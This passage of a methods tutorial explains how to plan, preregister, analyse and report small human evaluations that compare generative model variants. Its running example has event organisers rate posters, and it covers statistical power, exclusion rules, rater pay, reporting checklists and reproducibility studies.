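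The same happens with average ratings. When the raters' differences have a standard deviation of 1.11, as for A and B, a lead has to be at least 0.71 points to be significant in a paired t-test. If the true lead were 0.4 points, a significant result would overstate it by more than 75%. The measured lead of 0.83 points is just above the threshold. A team that reports only significant leads should expect a smaller lead if it repeats the study.

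Published effect sizes have the same bias, because journals and conferences are more likely to accept significant results. In the papers that Ortloff and colleagues analysed, studies with smaller samples tended to have larger effects. They expect the true effects to be smaller than the published ones and recommend allowing for this when planning a study. A team that bases its panel size on a large effect from another small panel will probably recruit too few people.

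### Ways to gain power, cheapest first

**Comparing fewer variants** costs no money and saves the raters' time. With two variants instead of three, the team tests only one pair and needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If 80% of people prefer the better variant, this raises the power of the sign test from 27% to 56%. Each rater can also judge 13 briefs in the time nine would take with three variants. However, dropping a variant doesn't make the remaining two easier to tell apart, and the team learns nothing about the one it dropped.

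**Planned comparisons** give the same gain without removing a variant. If the team mainly wants to know whether A beats B, it can plan that as its only test and report C's scores without testing them. Planning two comparisons helps less. With the Holm correction and 12 untied raters, at least 11 must agree on one pair before 10 are enough for a significant result on the other. Planning reduces the correction for testing many pairs, but it doesn't make the scores less noisy.

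**Clearer criteria** take some effort to write and test, but they can reduce the noise itself. If better wording lowered the standard deviation of the raters' differences from 1.11 to 0.8, the smallest lead that 12 raters could detect with 80% power would fall from 0.99 to 0.71 points. In comparisons of chatbots, Lee found that people's preferences varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt with users' own requests as with a fixed set of structured tasks and explicit scoring rules. However, such a set may not represent real use. Clearer wording also can't remove real differences in taste, which a team should want to preserve.

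**More prompts per rater** cost the raters' time. They average out the noise in each person's scores, but the gain shrinks quickly. Suppose A's true lead is 0.4 points, people's own preferences vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each judgement adds independent noise with a standard deviation of one point. If the team averages each rater's scores, a paired t-test with 12 raters has this power:

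| Prompts per rater | 1 | 3 | 9 | 18 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20% | 38% | 56% | 63% | 71% |

Using nine prompts instead of one nearly triples the power, while going from nine to 18 adds only seven percentage points. If the prompts are varied, using more of them also makes the result more likely to hold for new prompts.

Rating the same outputs repeatedly also averages out noise, but doesn't have this second benefit. Pérez and colleagues tested how well three or four people could replace a full panel by rating the same short videos up to ten times. They found the results comparable to those of a good automatic quality score, and consider the method useful for quick tests during development. The method depends on people mostly agreeing about which video looks better and differing mainly in strictness. It would work badly for a question of taste, because repeated ratings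 would only measure the same three or four tastes more precisely.

Adding raters usually costs the most, but it is the only way to learn more about how preferences vary between people. In the same example with nine prompts, doubling the panel from 12 to 24 raises power from 56% to 88%, which is more than 12 raters can achieve with any number of prompts. A larger panel can't correct for unrepresentative prompts, a misleading question, or raters drawn from the wrong group of people, and it makes the resulting wrong answer look more certain.

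## What should be fixed beforehand and reported afterwards?

In the running example, A's lead over B is significant if the team planned two comparisons but not if it planned three. A team that chooses the number of comparisons after seeing the scores can therefore get a significant result by choosing two, and may sincerely believe it had always planned only two. A plan dated before the team sees the scores prevents this.

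### A plan with dates

The team could plan the running example like this, with the first session on 15 March:

| Fixed by | Choice | In the running example | Error if the team chooses after seeing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Question | Do event organisers think A follows a brief better than B or C? | Presenting a surprise as a prediction |
| 1 March | Main criterion | Match to the brief | Picking the criterion with the largest lead |
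| 1 March | Variants | A, B and C | Dropping a variant to get a milder correction |
| 3 March | Prompts | Nine briefs drawn at random from user requests | Leaving out briefs on which the favourite did badly |
| 3 March | Panel | 12 event organisers who have never seen the system | Deciding that people who disliked A aren't typical users |
| 12 March | Presentation orders | All six orders, rotating from brief to brief | Moving a struggling variant to a better position halfway through |
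| 12 March | Exclusion rules | Unfinished session, identical answers or failed repeats | Removing people who disagree |
| 12 March | Main test | Exact Friedman test on raters' medians, then exact signed-rank tests without zero differences | Trying several tests and keeping the lowest p-value |
| 12 March | Correction | Holm, for all three pairs | Counting only the comparisons that worked |
| 12 March | Stopping rule | Stop when 12 raters have finished and passed the exclusion rules | Adding raters until the result is significant |

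Some of these errors are easy to quantify. If the variants are equally good and the team reports only the best of three unrelated criteria, the chance of a false positive for one pair rises from 5% to 14%. If the team tests after 12 raters and, when the result isn't significant, recruits 12 more and tests again, the chance is about 8%. Leaving out the film night and the yoga class would raise A's average lead over B from 0.78 to 1.03 points.

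Preregistration means storing the plan, with its date, where the team can't quietly change it. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) is the latest version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form for describing human evaluations of language systems. It recommends completing the form once the design is final but before the study starts. After that, the team should update it only if something unforeseen happens, such as a rater dropping out. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) reproduces 20 questions from an earlier version, including how researchers select outputs and what training raters get, and notes that most of the form can be completed in advance.

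A team that doesn't intend to publish can simply email the plan to someone outside the project. It can still run analyses that aren't in the plan, as long as it labels them exploratory. If it has to depart from the plan, it should record what changed, when, and whether anyone had already seen the scores.

### A pilot with two or three people

The pilot takes place before 12 March because it usually changes the plan. Two or three people who won't be on the panel go through the whole session to test the instructions, timing and blinding together.

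Even careful readers can interpret the same instructions differently. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) audited how papers describe human evaluations in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*. They tested their list of questions on five papers at a time and revised it after each of four rounds, then clarified more definitions while training the other people who would apply it.

The main analysis should exclude the pilot scores. The pilot raters may have answered a different version of the question, and a team that can choose whether to include their scores has another way to reach a significant result. The pilot should also use different briefs, so that nobody replaces one of the nine briefs in the main study because variant A did badly on it.

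The team can still use the scores to test the analysis script. If someone first shuffles the variant labels, the team can check for ties and for too many 5s without learning which variant is ahead.

### Experts, users and colleagues

Whether to recruit experts or intended users depends on whose judgement matters. Professional designers are better at spotting poor spacing, but event organisers know whether leaving out the entrance fee would cause trouble at the door. A panel with six of each can't reliably show whether the two groups differ, so a small study should normally choose one. All raters must read the language of the briefs well.

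Belz and Thomson's form has separate questions about whether raters are experts, whether they are paid, whether the researchers already knew them, and whether any of the researchers took part. The previous version had one broad question about the type of rater. In Mei and colleagues' audit, 13% of the papers that gave some background on their raters had used their own authors. Blinding is difficult when raters are authors or colleagues who know the system.

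Before the session, the team should tell raters how long it will take, how much they will be paid, what will be recorded, and that they can stop at any time. If the team wants to publish individual scores, the consent form must ask for permission, because it is hard to go back to 12 people for it a year later. University researchers usually also have to check whether the study needs an ethics review.

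Tang and colleagues replaced names with codes and collected no demographic data. Having no demographic data is a drawback when opinions may depend on age or background. But in a panel of 12, readers can easily identify a rater from their age, job and town, so it is safer to report totals for the whole panel.

Otani and colleagues paid $0.05 per task in their main study and calculated an hourly wage of $10 from the median task time of 18 seconds. This is a useful check, but people who work slowly and carefully earn less per hour. With a small panel, it is simpler to pay everyone the same for the planned length of the session, including instructions, practice and breaks. Raters whose scores the team later excludes should get the same pay.

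### Exclude for conduct, not for disagreement

Otani and colleagues suggest that filtering out raters afterwards, based on how well they agree with others, would improve data quality. This may help with a large crowd of online workers, some of whom click at random, but in a panel of 12 the filtering can decide the result.

Raters 3 and 6 are the only ones who preferred B to A. Removing them would increase A's average lead from 0.83 to 1.2 points and reduce the corrected p-value for A versus B from 0.086 to 0.016, making A the clear winner because the team had excluded everyone who preferred B.

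Exclusion rules should depend only on what a rater did. Tang and colleagues decided in advance to exclude anyone who used no more than two points of the scale, though nobody did. That rule is a little risky when the posters are good, since a rater may honestly think every one deserves a 4 or a 5. Giving all 27 posters the same score is a safer sign of carelessness.

The team can also use blinded repeats to decide which raters to exclude, but the limit needs some thought. Suppose the team repeats six posters and excludes anyone whose two scores for the same poster differ by more than one point on average. A person who scores at random would still pass 15% of the time. Suppose also that half of a careful rater's repeated scores match, five in twelve differ by one point and one in twelve differ by two. That rater would fail only 3% of the time, but a panel of 12 such raters would have about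 a one-in-three chance of losing at least one.

No exclusion limit avoids both errors with so few repeats. The team should apply its exclusion rule while still blinded, give any replacement the excluded rater's presentation orders, and report results with and without the exclusions.

### What a report must contain

Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers from language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 for 20 details about their human evaluations. Even though any mention of a detail counted, more than half of the papers reported seven or fewer. Nearly all named the qualities that people judged (98%), but few mentioned pay (29%), a decision about ethics review (11%) or statistical measures such as significance (9%). None used a power calculation to choose the sample size.

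*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to extract similar details for 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025. Only 19% of the descriptions mentioned annotator training. Papers that used people to evaluate a system gave less detail than papers that used them to build a data set, even though these details may be all that readers have for judging an evaluation's main claim.

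In 2022, the field's main conferences introduced a checklist covering such matters, which authors complete when they submit a paper. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement in reporting. It had already been getting better, and it improved more slowly afterwards. Many things could explain this pattern, but authors can't report information at submission that nobody recorded during the study.

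Otani and colleagues offer a short template, with a table and a paragraph to fill in. It covers the number of captions, ratings and raters, the scale and criteria, the raters' qualifications and pay, the instructions, the rating screen, and the level of agreement. It has no entry for presentation order, exclusions or the statistical test. Elsewhere, they recommend reporting significance and effect size, especially for low-budget studies.

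The Human Evaluation Datasheet is much longer, with five parts covering the study's resources, the systems, the outputs and raters, the criteria, and ethics. It lists images as a possible output, so it can also describe an image generator. For each criterion, researchers record the name and definition that raters saw, because two studies of "quality" may have measured different things. Belz and Thomson admit that completing the datasheet takes time, especially at first.

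For a small study of variants, the essentials fit in one table:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Variant versions and settings, number and source of prompts, how the team selected outputs, failures |
| Raters | Number recruited and analysed, experience, language skills, links to the team, consent, pay |
| Task | Exact question and labels, instructions, practice, a picture of the screen |
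| Procedure | Blinding, presentation orders, breaks, place or website |
| Data | Ratings per output, missing scores, exclusions with reasons, how the team summarised each rater's scores |
| Results | Score distributions, tests and corrections, differences with intervals, agreement |
| Plan | Date, where to find it, and every departure from it |

### When other teams try to repeat a study

ReproHum is a large project in which several institutions test whether human evaluations of language systems give the same results when others repeat them. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) reports early findings that made the project rethink its entire approach. According to the paper's subtitle, assessing the reproducibility of previous evaluations is impossible. That year, Belz and colleagues estimated that as few as 5% of papers were repeatable without significant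 barriers, or 20% with the original authors' help.

Attempts to repeat studies have also uncovered errors that readers could not have noticed, such as faulty rating screens, software bugs, and the exclusion of raters or scores without good reason.

In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser tried to repeat a comparison of the fluency of text from several language models, but could not reproduce the results. They had limited information about the original study, could not recruit from the same group of people, and did not have the original participants' individual answers. Their participants were more inclined to prefer one of the systems' responses. Without the original individual answers, it is hard to tell whether the original raters had different preferences or just used the answer options differently.

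This doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, since either panel could be the unusual one. A second team needs each rater's scores to combine its data with the first team's or to find out where the two sets of data differ.

### A model results paragraph

For the running example, the results could read:

> Twelve event organisers scored posters from variants A, B and C for nine briefs. They rated how well each poster matched its brief, from 1 to 5, in counterbalanced order and without knowing which variant made it. The analysis used each rater's median score for each variant. The variants' ranks differed (Friedman Q = 10.09, exact p = 0.005, Kendall's W = 0.42). Exact signed-rank tests found a significant difference between A and C (p = 0.006), but not between A and B (p = 0.086) or B and C (p = 0.186). These tests excluded zero differences, and their p-values are Holm-corrected for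 three pairs. A's mean lead over B was 0.83 points (uncorrected 95% interval 0.13 to 1.54). These results do not show that any two variants are equally good, or how the variants would compare on other briefs.

The word "uncorrected" matters here. Without it, readers might wonder why the interval for A and B excludes zero when the difference isn't significant.

It is safest to have the analysis script print these numbers, because people make mistakes when they copy them. Mei and colleagues give the agreement on yes-or-no questions as 73% in a model paragraph about their own study, but as 81% in their methods section.

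### Files to release

*With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), another ReproHum study, repeated an evaluation of a tool that finds missing or added content in translations. The researchers published the raters' answers, their code and a completed Human Evaluation Datasheet. A team comparing image or design variants should release:

- **Outputs:** all 27 posters under the codes that raters saw, with the briefs, seeds and settings, and the key that links codes to variants.
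- **Scores:** one row per rating, with codes for the rater and poster, the score, and whether it was a repeat. With six repeated posters, 12 raters produce 396 rows. Excluded raters' scores belong in the file too, with the reason for exclusion.
- **Orders:** the position in which each rater saw each poster, and the program that generated the orders.
- **Code:** the script that turns the individual scores into the published results, with the versions of the software it uses.
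- **Documents:** the dated plan, the instructions, and pictures of the rating screens.

If the posters contain confidential material, the team can still release the scores and the code. Before publishing anything, it should ask someone who did not work on the study to reproduce the Friedman statistic of 10.09 from the files. Someone who gets 9.04 has left out the correction for ties.
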